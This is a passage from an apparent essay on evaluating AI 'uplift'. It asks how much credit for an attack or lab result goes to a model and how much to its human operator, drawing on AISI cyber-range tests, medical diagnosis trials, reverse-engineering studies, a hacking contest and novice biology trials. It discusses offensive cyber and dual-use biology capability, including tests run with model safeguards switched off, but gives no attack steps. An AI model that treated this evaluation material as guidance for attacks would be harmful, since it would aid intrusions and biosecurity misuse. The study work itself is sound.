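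*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the limits listed in AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results apply to someone who has bypassed them or stolen the model, and less to an ordinary customer. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The median attack lasted 15 hours or more, so a real team would have had most of a day to notice it. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

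The models also had an unintended head start. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Repeating the test does not average this out, since the mistake was part of the range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on that range too, so the mistake alone did not make the attack easy, but AISI would have to correct the router and rerun the test to find out how much the mistake helped.

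Despite this, the NCSC drew practical conclusions without waiting for a trial with human participants, and it is hard to see why it should have waited. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that the progress of such models changes their "risk calculus".

### Doctors and biology novices who scored below the model

In an early example from medicine, human involvement seemed to lower a model's performance. The 2024 trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reported a median score of 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 76 per cent for physicians who used it. Those who favour testing the model alone will treat the first score as the important result, since they see the second as reflecting how physicians handled an unfamiliar tool.

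The trial does not settle whether that reading is right. Sánchez points out that its margins of error were wide. The effect of access to the model was between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 8, and the model's lead over physicians with conventional resources was between 2 and 30 points. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they tested none of these explanations. If poor prompting was the cause, the model's score of 92 also depended partly on human skill, because someone on the research team had to write a good prompt to get it.

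Later trials make the gap look less permanent. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a system designed in response to the 2024 result, in which GPT-4 had standing instructions for working with a clinician. Clinicians who used the system trailed it by much less than in the 2024 study. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about treating patients that often had no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without.

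Students can gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of answers, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85 per cent of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

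The format of a model's advice also matters. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, it had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These results partly support testing the model alone. If better interfaces and more practice bring people closer to what the model can do, a trial with today's users will soon understate how much access to the model helps, and the model's own score may better predict how much it will help users next year. But the results also show that two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they help a user, depending on how they present information.

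Beginners in biology also did worse than the models, even though access to the models helped them substantially. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked at a computer on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten of them alternated between using several leading 2025 models and using only the internet; the other 47 stayed in one condition. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about three and a half.

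The best model alone did even better on most of the tests where the paper makes this comparison. The table shows the results for four of them, in per cent.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Novices' added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3 | 49.2 | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology) | 42.2 | 60.5 | −18.3 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) | +0.2 |
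| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8 | 21.1 (best model) | +6.7 |

Zhang and colleagues think that participants were not using the models as well as they could have. They found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and that about half of the participants were unsure what to do when the models disagreed.

The losses of 24 and 18 points are more convincing than the gain of 6.7 points because they occurred despite the novices' advantages over the models alone. On these tests, the models alone answered each question from a single prompt, while the novices had far longer, could consult several models, and could use one that searched the internet and wrote research reports. Any of these advantages could have raised a pair's score without the novice adding knowledge or judgement. A few participants also found questions from Humanity's Last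 Exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The gain may therefore owe little to the novices' own thinking.

### Neither a floor nor a ceiling

An operator and a model together can score lower than the model alone, because people don't reliably leave the work to the model even when they could. The physicians and the biology novices could have copied the model's answers, and on average they would have scored higher if they had. An operator has fewer chances to lower an agent's score, because they don't have to approve or carry out every step. But they can still describe the goal badly, interrupt a run that was going well or run out of money. They may also have a version of the model that refuses.

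A person and a model working together can score higher than the model does alone. AISI acknowledges that a human steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy, where the older model had the most room to gain. When an agent fails because it cannot recover from a simple error, one typed correction from a person may let it complete the attack, which raises the score from zero to full marks if only complete attacks count.

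A failed run does not show how close the agent was to that point. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's tests of models that anyone can download, notes that the cyber ranges cannot show why a model failed. It may lack the hacking ability, or it may be unable to keep a plan going through a long attack. Both kinds of model could score zero, but a beginner would do better with the second kind, because someone with no technical knowledge might be able to help with the planning but not with the hacking.

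The relation to the access effect follows from the definitions:

access effect = model-alone score + operator's added value − operator's score without the model

In the invented example with five scores, the model-alone score is 50 for both groups, but the access effect is 35 points for novices (50 + 5 − 20) and 15 for experts (50 + 25 − 60). The model-alone score equals the access effect only when the other two terms cancel out, as they do when an operator scores zero without the model and doesn't change the model's score when working with it.

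The case for testing the model alone is strongest for complete beginners attempting hard attacks. People without AI almost always failed RAND's harder challenges, and Claude Code solved all of them. The access effect for beginners would therefore be nearly 100 percentage points, minus whatever they lost by handling the agent worse than RAND's staff did. That loss is the only unknown, and a small trial could measure it. The case is much weaker for skilled attackers, because they can do a good deal unaided and may add a good deal to the model, and a test without them measures neither amount.

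### Expertise in the set-up

Even when nobody intervenes during a run, skilled people have usually chosen the task, given the model its tools and decided when the run will stop. The score depends on all of these choices.

Even without a skilled operator, a test can include human skill in how its task is designed. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public CTFs to building its own ranges, with realistic networks and defensive software. Building such a network takes expertise, as does setting an objective that the model can pursue and the evaluator can check. Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents that did well on directed tasks did worse in more realistic tests with less direction. Knowing where to look is part of a hacker's skill, and in a directed test the evaluator supplies it.

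Task design also affects trials with people. In the biology study's long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper. Participants with models scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed most of the work that a model could have helped with.

Tools affected the results of a ranking by the consultancy Booz Allen (2026), which tested 18 American and Chinese models. Each model had its own machine and issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software, because the firm wanted to measure the model without the engineering that normally surrounds it. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. But as the title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* indicates, the ranking no longer held after a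 small change to the models' tools. Testing without tools measures ability under a condition that few attackers would choose, since they can install the software too, so it does not isolate the model's true ability either.

The stopping point may matter most. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them The Last Ones. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computation that the models could use, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount:

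steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes 8 of 32 steps with a million tokens. If b is 6, it will complete 14 steps with ten million tokens and 20 with a hundred million. AISI saw no plateau, so there was no natural place to stop and the evaluator had to choose a token limit.

The Zero Energy results show how much that choice can matter. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million cap AISI had set when it estimated the length of task that models can handle. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures, as would a beginner who gave up after a day.

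Two evaluators can therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", or the model may have had different amounts of time and different starting positions in the two tests. In either case the difference comes from the set-ups, and a reader who saw only one result would take that result for a property of the model.

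Evaluators' own work can also improve the results. When AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. In some of these methods a person worked alongside the agent, while in others engineers only built an automated test around it beforehand. Evaluators using the second kind could truthfully report that nobody steered the model, even though the engineers' skill helped produce the result.

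Some of this expertise still belongs in the model's score. The rule for trials of access, to count whatever would still be available after release, also works here. Every user of Claude Code benefits from the skill Anthropic's engineers put into it, so that skill is part of what the release adds, as is supporting software that anyone can download. An evaluator's knowledge of where to point the agent doesn't count, because it does not come with the product. By this rule, RAND's retest is a better guide than Zero Energy to what a beginner can do today, because the public can install the agent that RAND used, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

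## The view that the credit differs by skill level, and the evidence on who gains more

An access effect is an average over the people the researchers recruited. In the invented example with five scores, access to the model adds 35 points for novices and 15 for experts. The average effect would be 25 points in a trial with equal numbers of each and 33 in a trial with nine novices for every expert, though the model and the tasks are identical. People who hold the third position conclude that a model has no single contribution to measure, and that evaluators should report a separate figure for each skill level.

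The average effect is most misleading when a model helps one group and hurts the other. Suppose it raises every novice's score by 10 points and lowers every expert's by 10, perhaps because experts waste time checking suggestions they did not need. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average effect will be zero. In Meta's 2024 experiment, novices completed more phases with the model and experts completed fewer, which may reflect this pattern, but neither change was significant.

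A study can also find a large average gain without showing who gained. In the penetration test that Yu and colleagues ran with 20 matched pairs, the person with the model scored higher in 18 pairs, and the group averages were 66 points with the model and 27 without. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without the model, while the highest score with it was 135. One person's score can't show that the strongest testers have little to gain, because nobody knows what that person would have scored with the model. Yu and colleagues paired people of similar experience, so their data could show whether the gap within pairs narrows as experience grows, but their main analysis compares the two groups as wholes.

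### A study design from radiology

Radiologists have worked on this problem for decades, because a computer aid that marks suspicious spots on a scan helps some doctors more than others and works better on some scans. They usually test such aids with a multi-reader multi-case study, in which multiple doctors (the readers) interpret scans from multiple patients (the cases). The US FDA recommends this design to device manufacturers in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022).

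The researchers recruit readers who resemble the doctors who would use the aid, and collect cases that resemble those doctors' patients. In the fully crossed design, every reader interprets every case twice, once with the aid and once without, in random order. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two readings so that readers do not remember the case. The researchers calculate each reader's accuracy under both conditions, average the differences, and compute a margin of error that accounts for the choice of both readers and cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* mentions a split-plot design as the alternative, which saves work by having each group of readers interpret only some of the cases.

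The statisticians Roe and Metz proposed a model for data of this kind in 1997, which Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, writes out in full. Without its terms for whether the patient has the disease, and with operators and tasks in place of readers and cases, it becomes

score = average + aid + operator + task + (aid × operator) + (aid × task) + (operator × task) + remainder

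The aid term is the average effect of having the model. The operator and task terms account for differences in people's skill and tasks' difficulty. The three terms in brackets are interactions. Aid × operator is how much more or less one person gains from the model than the average person, and aid × task is how much more or less the model helps on one task than on the average task. Operator × task covers cases such as a web specialist getting a web challenge.

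The remainder mixes luck with effects specific to one person using the model on one task. Roe and Metz note that researchers cannot separate these unless the same reader repeats the same case under the same conditions. A radiologist could reread a case after a long enough gap, but a hacker who has solved a challenge could not repeat it under the same conditions.

In the statistical model, the aid × operator term represents how the gain from AI assistance varies between operators. Part of it is shared by everyone at the same skill level, and the difference in this part between novices and experts is the skill interaction. The rest varies among individuals at the same level. If that variation is large, the average gain for novices covers people who gain very different amounts, so the objection to a single average applies to it too.

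The operators and tasks in a study both have to count as samples, since a regulator cares about people who were not in the trial and systems that nobody tested. Let V₁ be the variance in how much different operators gain, V₂ the variance in the gain between tasks, and V₃ the variance of everything else. With n operators who all attempt k tasks in both conditions, the variance of the estimated access effect is

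V₁/n + V₂/k + V₃/(n × k)

Adding operators shrinks the first and last terms but does not change the middle one. The table below shows approximate 95 per cent margins of error if gains typically vary by 20 points between operators and 20 points between tasks, with 40 points of remaining variation.

| Operators | Tasks | Margin for these exact tasks | Margin for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
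| 100 | 2 | ±7 points | ±29 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | ±2 points | ±28 points |
| 20 | 20 | ±10 points | ±13 points |

A study of a thousand people on two tasks gives very precise results for those tasks but poor evidence about hacking in general. A study of twenty people on twenty tasks would be far more informative, even though it would produce fewer results.

By the same arithmetic, studies with fewer readers need more patients. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, plan a comparison of two kinds of heart scan, using an earlier study to estimate the variances. The comparison would need 170 patients with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

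Researchers may still treat the cases as fixed if they limit their conclusions to those cases. Hillis and Schartz suggest doing this when comparing trainee doctors with qualified radiologists, because each reader belongs to only one group and the comparison would otherwise have too little statistical power. They complain that published studies often fail to state whether their conclusions apply to other readers, other cases or both. A hacking study with two tasks can establish that novices gained more on those tasks, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that novices gain more in general.

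Hacking studies also can't use a fully crossed design, because each person needs different tasks for the two conditions. The operator × task term then no longer cancels out, so a web specialist who happens to get web tasks in one condition can skew the result. More people and more tasks can make up for this, but when tasks take hours, each person can attempt fewer of them.

The FDA's rule for subgroups would be a good one for studies of AI-assisted hacking to adopt. Under it, manufacturers should report results for important subsets of patients, but a subset has to be large enough for a significance test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. By that standard, an AI company that claims its model gives novices little help needs a trial with enough novices to support the claim.

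### Students, residents and faculty

Ten years before he proposed his theorem about people and information resources, Charles Friedman helped to run a study large enough to compare levels of training. For *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and their co-workers recruited 216 people at three American medical centres. A third were senior medical students, a third were residents (doctors in specialist training) and a third were faculty physicians. Each participant listed possible diagnoses for nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs, ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference.

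The right diagnosis appeared on 39.5 per cent of the lists before people consulted the program and on 45.4 per cent afterwards, a net gain of about six points. After the consultation, people added the right diagnosis in 12 per cent of cases and dropped it in 6 per cent.

Students gained more than residents and faculty. The researchers tested this difference directly, and it was only just significant (p = 0.048). The choice of program made a clearer difference. Users of Quick Medical Reference improved by 0.45 standard deviations and users of ILIAD by 0.20.

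The study had no control group, and everyone answered alone before answering with the program, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the case a second time. This would inflate everyone's gain, but it would distort the comparison between skill levels only if a second look helps students more than experienced doctors. That is plausible, since students are more likely to have missed something obvious the first time. The study modestly supports the idea that the least skilled gain most, but it tested programs that have long since been superseded.

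More recent research suggests that the pattern may not hold among people who are already qualified. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a study of 140 radiologists, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2024. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. Some did better with the AI and others did worse, with changes in average error ranging from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialising in chest scans and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain. Accuracy without the AI was not a statistically significant predictor either.

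The last of these results depended on avoiding an error that hacking studies could easily make. Suppose ten equally skilled hackers gain nothing from a model. On the unaided test, five are unlucky and score 30, while the other five are lucky and score 70. With the model, luck evens out and both groups average 50. The weak group appears to have gained 20 points and the strong group to have lost 20, though only their luck changed, because the bad luck that put hackers in the weak group also made their later gain look bigger.

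The radiology researchers avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and gains on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but entirely false relationship in which the least accurate radiologists seemed to benefit most. Researchers running a hacking trial can avoid the same error by giving participants a separate skills test before the experiment.

The two studies can both be right. Friedman and his colleagues compared medical students with experienced physicians, while every participant in the radiology study was already a radiologist. A model may help beginners more than professionals, but differences in skill among professionals may have little effect on how much it helps them. Trials of language models fit the idea that beginners gain more, since students in the rheumatology trial gained 45 points and physicians in the 2024 trial gained almost nothing.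 But those trials used different cases, so the difference between their results isn't an estimate of how much the benefit depends on skill.

### Points, ratios and odds

Even with perfect data, the answer to who gained more may depend on how the gain is measured. If a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 20 per cent and experts' from 50 to 70 per cent, experts gain more in percentage points (20 against 15), but novices gain more in relative terms because their rate quadruples.

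| Measure | Novices | Experts | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in percentage points | 15 | 20 | Experts |
| Success rate, multiplied by | 4 | 1.4 | Novices |
| Odds of success, multiplied by | 4.75 | 2.33 | Novices |
| Reduction in failures | 16% | 40% | Experts |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so novices go from 5/95 to 20/80. All four lines describe the same data, but the model narrows the gap between the groups on two measures and widens it on the other two.

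These disagreements stem partly from the choice of measure. Novices who start at a 5 per cent success rate can quadruple it, but experts who start at 50 per cent can at most double theirs. Statisticians often prefer odds because they have no such ceiling. If the model multiplied everyone's odds by 4.75, novices would rise from 5 to 20 per cent and experts from 50 to about 83 per cent. An analyst using odds would report no skill interaction, while one using percentage points would report that experts gained more than twice as much as novices.

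The best measure depends on the decision. Someone estimating how many more attacks will succeed needs the percentage-point rise in each group's success rate, multiplied by the number of people in that group who will try. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts each make one attempt, the model could add 1,500 successes by novices and only 20 by experts, even though the experts' success rate rose by 20 points and the novices' by 15. Someone who wants to know how much the typical successful attacker will change needs each group's total successes with and without the model. In this example, novices account for 500 of 550 successes without the model and 2,000 of 2,070 with it. Neither calculation uses the ratio of success rates with and without the model, which is usually the headline result.

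A trial should therefore publish the success rates of all four groups, which RAND's summary leaves out, so that readers can calculate any measure they like. If one skill level gains and the other loses, the one that gained comes out ahead on every measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. Such a result is therefore the strongest evidence that each skill level needs its own figure.

The measured benefit of AI can also depend on the outcome chosen. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a multi-reader multi-case study, doctors with AI worked faster and were modestly better at ranking suspicious growths above harmless ones, but their diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. A hacking study could likewise find that AI saves experts a great deal of time without helping them solve more tasks.

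### Novices and experts reading compiled programs

*Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented in February 2026, tested novices and experts at reverse engineering, both with and without a model. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts use it to study malicious software and find weaknesses in programs.

Of the 48 participants, 24 described themselves as novices and 24 as experts. Each examined two programs written for the study, an imitation server and an encrypted file manager, in random order, and had access to a model for one of them, chosen at random. Participants could read the programs with a professional tool but not run them. The model could summarise a section of code, suggest names for its parts, identify standard algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. Most of this required only a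 right-click, with a prompt the researchers had written.

Participants then explained in writing how someone could obtain the secret the program protected. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98 per cent of the individual points. Basque and colleagues divided each score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

Novices averaged about 0.04 points a minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a 98 per cent improvement when calculated from the unrounded figures (p = 0.03). Experts improved slightly, but not significantly. Novices with the model did not differ significantly from experts, whether or not the experts had it. Basque and colleagues conclude that the model narrows the gap in expertise and that novices with it match experts. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the team works, calls the model an "equalizer" in its summary of the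 study.

The statistics do not establish this, because Basque and colleagues tested the novices' and experts' gains separately and never tested whether they differed. Suppose novices gained 10 points and experts 6, each with a standard error of 4.5. The novices' gain is significant (p = 0.03) and the experts' is not (p = 0.18). But the difference between the gains is only 4 points, with a standard error of 6.4 (p = 0.53), so results like these would often occur even if the model helped both groups equally.

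The researchers should have compared the 24 novices' gains from using the model with the 24 experts' gains, which would have been easy because everyone worked once with the model and once without. Instead they treated the sessions with and without the model as if they came from different people, which lost some of the precision of comparing people with themselves.

The claim that assisted novices match experts has a similar weakness, because with 24 people in each group, a fairly large difference can fail to reach significance. To show that novices had caught up, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest gap they would treat as negligible, then rule out anything larger. This is an equivalence test, or a non-inferiority test if the only concern is whether novices do worse.

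The size of the gap between experts and novices without the model is also uncertain. As a check that the experts were more skilled, the paper reports average scores without the model of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices. But these are exactly the averages you get from its table of all sessions, with and without the model. The novices' unaided rate also suggests that the check included sessions with the model. It is 0.06 in the check but 0.04 in the main result, and 0.06 is about midway between 0.04 and their rate with the model, 0.07. The experts were very probably better, since they reported an average of six years of experience and the novices two. But if the check did include sessions with the model, it doesn't show how far ahead the experts were without it.

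A doubled scoring rate doesn't mean that understanding doubled. Somebody who gives up after ten minutes with 2 points earns 0.2 points per minute, while somebody who gets all 8 points in an hour earns 0.13, but for most attacks the second person is more dangerous. The novices' average scores over all sessions, 3.79 out of 8 on the server and 2.46 on the file manager, suggest that few of them reached a full solution.

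The scoring favoured the kind of help the model was good at. Five of the 16 points available on the two programs were for naming a standard algorithm, such as a common encryption method. Models correctly named functions that carried out standard algorithms 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people. People did slightly better on the other functions, though not significantly. An expert may recognise a standard algorithm on sight, but a novice can get its name from the model with one click. The novices might have gained much less on a program made up mostly of unusual code.

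With only two programs, nobody can estimate how much this matters. The programs may not have been equally hard, since both groups scored more than a point lower on the file manager. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty when people worked without the model. They also state that 43 of the 48 participants agreed the two were similar, but their table of answers shows 31. Random assignment makes up for unequal difficulty only if about half of each group had the model for the easier program.

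Basque and colleagues' more detailed results suggest that even a separate figure for each skill level hides large differences between tasks and between people. Experts with the model spent much less time on four functions that used standard algorithms and much more on two that used custom code. Their overall rate hardly changed, which on its own would suggest that the model did nothing for them. Novices' results varied widely from person to person. When the researchers ranked everyone's model-assisted results, five of the top ten were novices, but so were nine of the bottom ten. The top ten averaged 0.17 points a minute and the bottom ten 0.02.

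The models were mostly from 2024, with GPT-4o as the default, and they could not run the programs or act without being asked. The participants had all used language models for this work before. Even the novices had two years' experience on average, much more than the complete beginners in some of the companies' thresholds. The result is best read as historical evidence, which suggests that chatbots of that period helped people with some training understand programs faster. It does not establish whether they helped experts any less.

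### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* has far more participants but no random assignment. The company, which runs hacking exercises and sells training, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine fields. The report compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, at successive levels of the ranking.

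| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, as a multiple of human-only teams' | AI teams' speed, as a multiple of human-only teams' |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI seems to improve solve rate most for the weakest teams and speed most for the strongest. Hack The Box describes the elite AI teams as much faster but not much more capable. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

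The figure of 3.2 depends heavily on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged these ratios. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge 40 per cent of the time and human-only teams solved it 20 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 2. If the rates on a harder challenge were 2 and 0.2 per cent, the ratio would be 10. The average would be 6, although the AI teams would have solved only about twice as many challenges overall. When Hack The Box counted only teams that had solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

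How the AI teams' advantage changed with difficulty also depends on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio. AI teams solved 42.6 per cent of the very easy challenges and human-only teams 19.1 per cent, a lead of 23.5 points. On the easy challenges the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 per cent, a lead of 14.2 points. The lead in points shrank as the challenges got harder, but the company's average ratio grew from the very easy challenges through to the medium ones, where it peaked at 3.89. The company's advice to give AI tools to mid-career staff first rests largely on that peak.

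None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI, because the teams chose whether to use it. A team that connects an agent to a hacking platform before a contest is probably more motivated and better prepared than the average entrant. The human-only side included many casual participants, more than half of whom solved nothing. The gap across all teams therefore reflects differences in effort and preparation as well as the effect of the agents. NeuroGrid did not control which teams used AI, although Hack The Box calls it the largest controlled comparison of its kind.

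Ranking the teams by their final position does not solve this, because AI affects where a team finishes. A moderately skilled team with a good agent may finish among the elite, so the comparison at the top may set moderately skilled people with AI against highly skilled people without it. If the company took the top 5 per cent of each kind of team, the elite AI group also had only six teams. To find out whether skilled teams gain less from AI, the company would have needed to rank them on an earlier contest that they all entered without it.

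Part of the decline from 3.2 to 1.69 also comes from the ceiling on solve rates. If the best human-only teams solve 60 per cent of the challenges, the AI teams' rate can be at most 1.67 times as high, because no team can exceed 100 per cent. The speed figures, like RAND's, leave out everyone who failed. If AI let more weak teams finish, their slow times would shrink AI's measured speed advantage among all teams, but much less among the top-ranked ones. That alone could make the advantage seem to grow with skill.

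The company has a commercial interest in concluding that AI helps well-trained people most and that employers should invest in training. That is no reason to think its counts are wrong, and it did publish a human-only victory at the top. But it treats a contest between self-selected teams as a guide to hiring, which its figures can't support.

### Levelling or amplifying

Researchers disagree about whether AI helps less skilled people more, which narrows the gap between them and skilled people, or helps skilled people more, which widens it. The same model can do either, depending on how hard the tasks are.

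On a hypothetical difficulty scale from 1 to 12, novices can manage tasks up to level 2 and experts up to level 6, and a chatbot lets everyone manage tasks three levels harder.

| Tasks in the study | Novices solve | Experts solve | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 6 | 2, then 5 with the model | 6, then 6 with the model | Levelling |
| Levels 7 to 12 | 0, then 0 with the model | 0, then 3 with the model | Amplifying |

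The chatbot gives everyone the same help. The first study shows levelling because the experts could already solve every task without it, so only the novices could improve. The second shows amplification because its tasks are too hard for the novices even with the chatbot. Tasks that are too hard for both groups even with its help, as the harder attack chains in RAND's trial mostly were, reveal little about who benefits.

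An agent that does the whole job changes this pattern. If it can complete tasks up to level 8 by itself, everyone who leaves the work to it reaches level 8. Novices gain six levels and experts gain two, and the gap between them disappears on tasks within the agent's range. Experts may still be able to take the agent further than novices can, if their skill adds something the agent lacks.

The evidence on chatbots leans towards less skilled users gaining more on tasks of moderate difficulty. The results of Friedman and his co-workers, Meta, RAND and Basque all point that way, but only Friedman and his co-workers tested the difference between skill levels and found it significant, and their study was in medicine in the 1990s. Zhang and colleagues' biology study compared novices with models, novices without models, models alone and experts without models. It can therefore show whether models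 can substitute for expertise, but not whether novices gain more from using a model than experts do.

Yu and colleagues provide a hint of how levelling may work with an agent. Thirteen of their 20 participants with the model found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. Once inside, the two groups found weaknesses on about the same number of machines, 7.8 and 8.0 on average. The model seems to have helped more people get into the internal network without helping them find more once there. But the three who succeeded without it were probably unusually skilled, so the similar averages might also mean that the model brought less skilled people up to their level.

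For current agents, the case that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on many tasks no longer depends on small differences in a trial. If novices can run Claude Code as RAND's staff did, novices and experts will both succeed on RAND's challenges nearly every time, and the novices will have gained more because they started lower. On tasks that agents still fail, either group could gain more from AI, and no published experiment has measured which does.

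The third position is right that an average over novices and experts is a poor guide to decisions about either group. But separate figures for each skill level are still averages over tasks, and gains on one kind of code can cancel losses on another, as Basque's experts show. Evaluators who report results by skill should therefore also report them by task type and difficulty, with success rates for every group. Even then, they would know only what a typical novice or expert gains, which may differ greatly from what the model did for a particular person in a particular intrusion.

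## The view that credit should be read from the record of the work

People who hold the fourth position would assign credit by reading the record of the prompts the operator typed, the model's replies and the commands that ran. Investigators of a real break-in have this record, but they can't rerun the break-in without the model or randomly assign criminals to a control group. Supporters of this view would also read transcripts from trials, because scores show whether people did better with a model but not how.

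Some questions can be answered conclusively from the record. If an operator typed one sentence naming a goal and an agent did the rest, the hacking knowledge did not come from the operator's messages. If the operator entered the decisive command before the model had suggested anything like it, the model did not supply that step. Records can also help distinguish cases that look the same in averages. A novice who succeeds at five tasks the model would have failed alone adds the same net amount as one who succeeds at 15 such tasks but fails ten the model would have completed. Transcripts of a novice overruling correct suggestions would point to the second case.

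Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, go further and argue for "description over power" (statistical power). They ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with the model completed the three-day task at the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time.

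They think people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for a formal test of uplift to make sense. They would rather have researchers log the number and type of mistakes at each stage and give direct observation the same weight as the scores. In an early version of their set-up, a model that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. An observer could see that the fault lay in the advice, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

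The case against significance tests is much stronger for ten people than for 150, because randomising larger groups tends to balance out differences between people. Describing how participants worked also requires a comparison group. People following a web page written for different equipment get confused too, so observers have to count confusion both with and without the model before blaming the model for it. Credit is also harder to read from the pilot's record because experts helped participants who got stuck, and so contributed to some of the later progress.

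### The biology trial and its transcripts

The biology trial that blocked language models in its control arm is the best example of what transcripts can add. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks without human guidance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core workflow, as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

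This needed explaining because the models had done well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3, an OpenAI model used in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Part of the explanation is that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but far fewer people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing, or cut it by about three quarters.

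People with models also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people account for the lead at successive steps.

Many readers had a simpler explanation, tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through hands-on practice. They thought the models gave good enough instructions but the novices could not carry them out. The trial's transcripts already cast some doubt on this. One task required participants to choose the right materials by analysing genetic sequences before any bench work, and the models frequently got the sequences and materials wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the controls but were right about as often.

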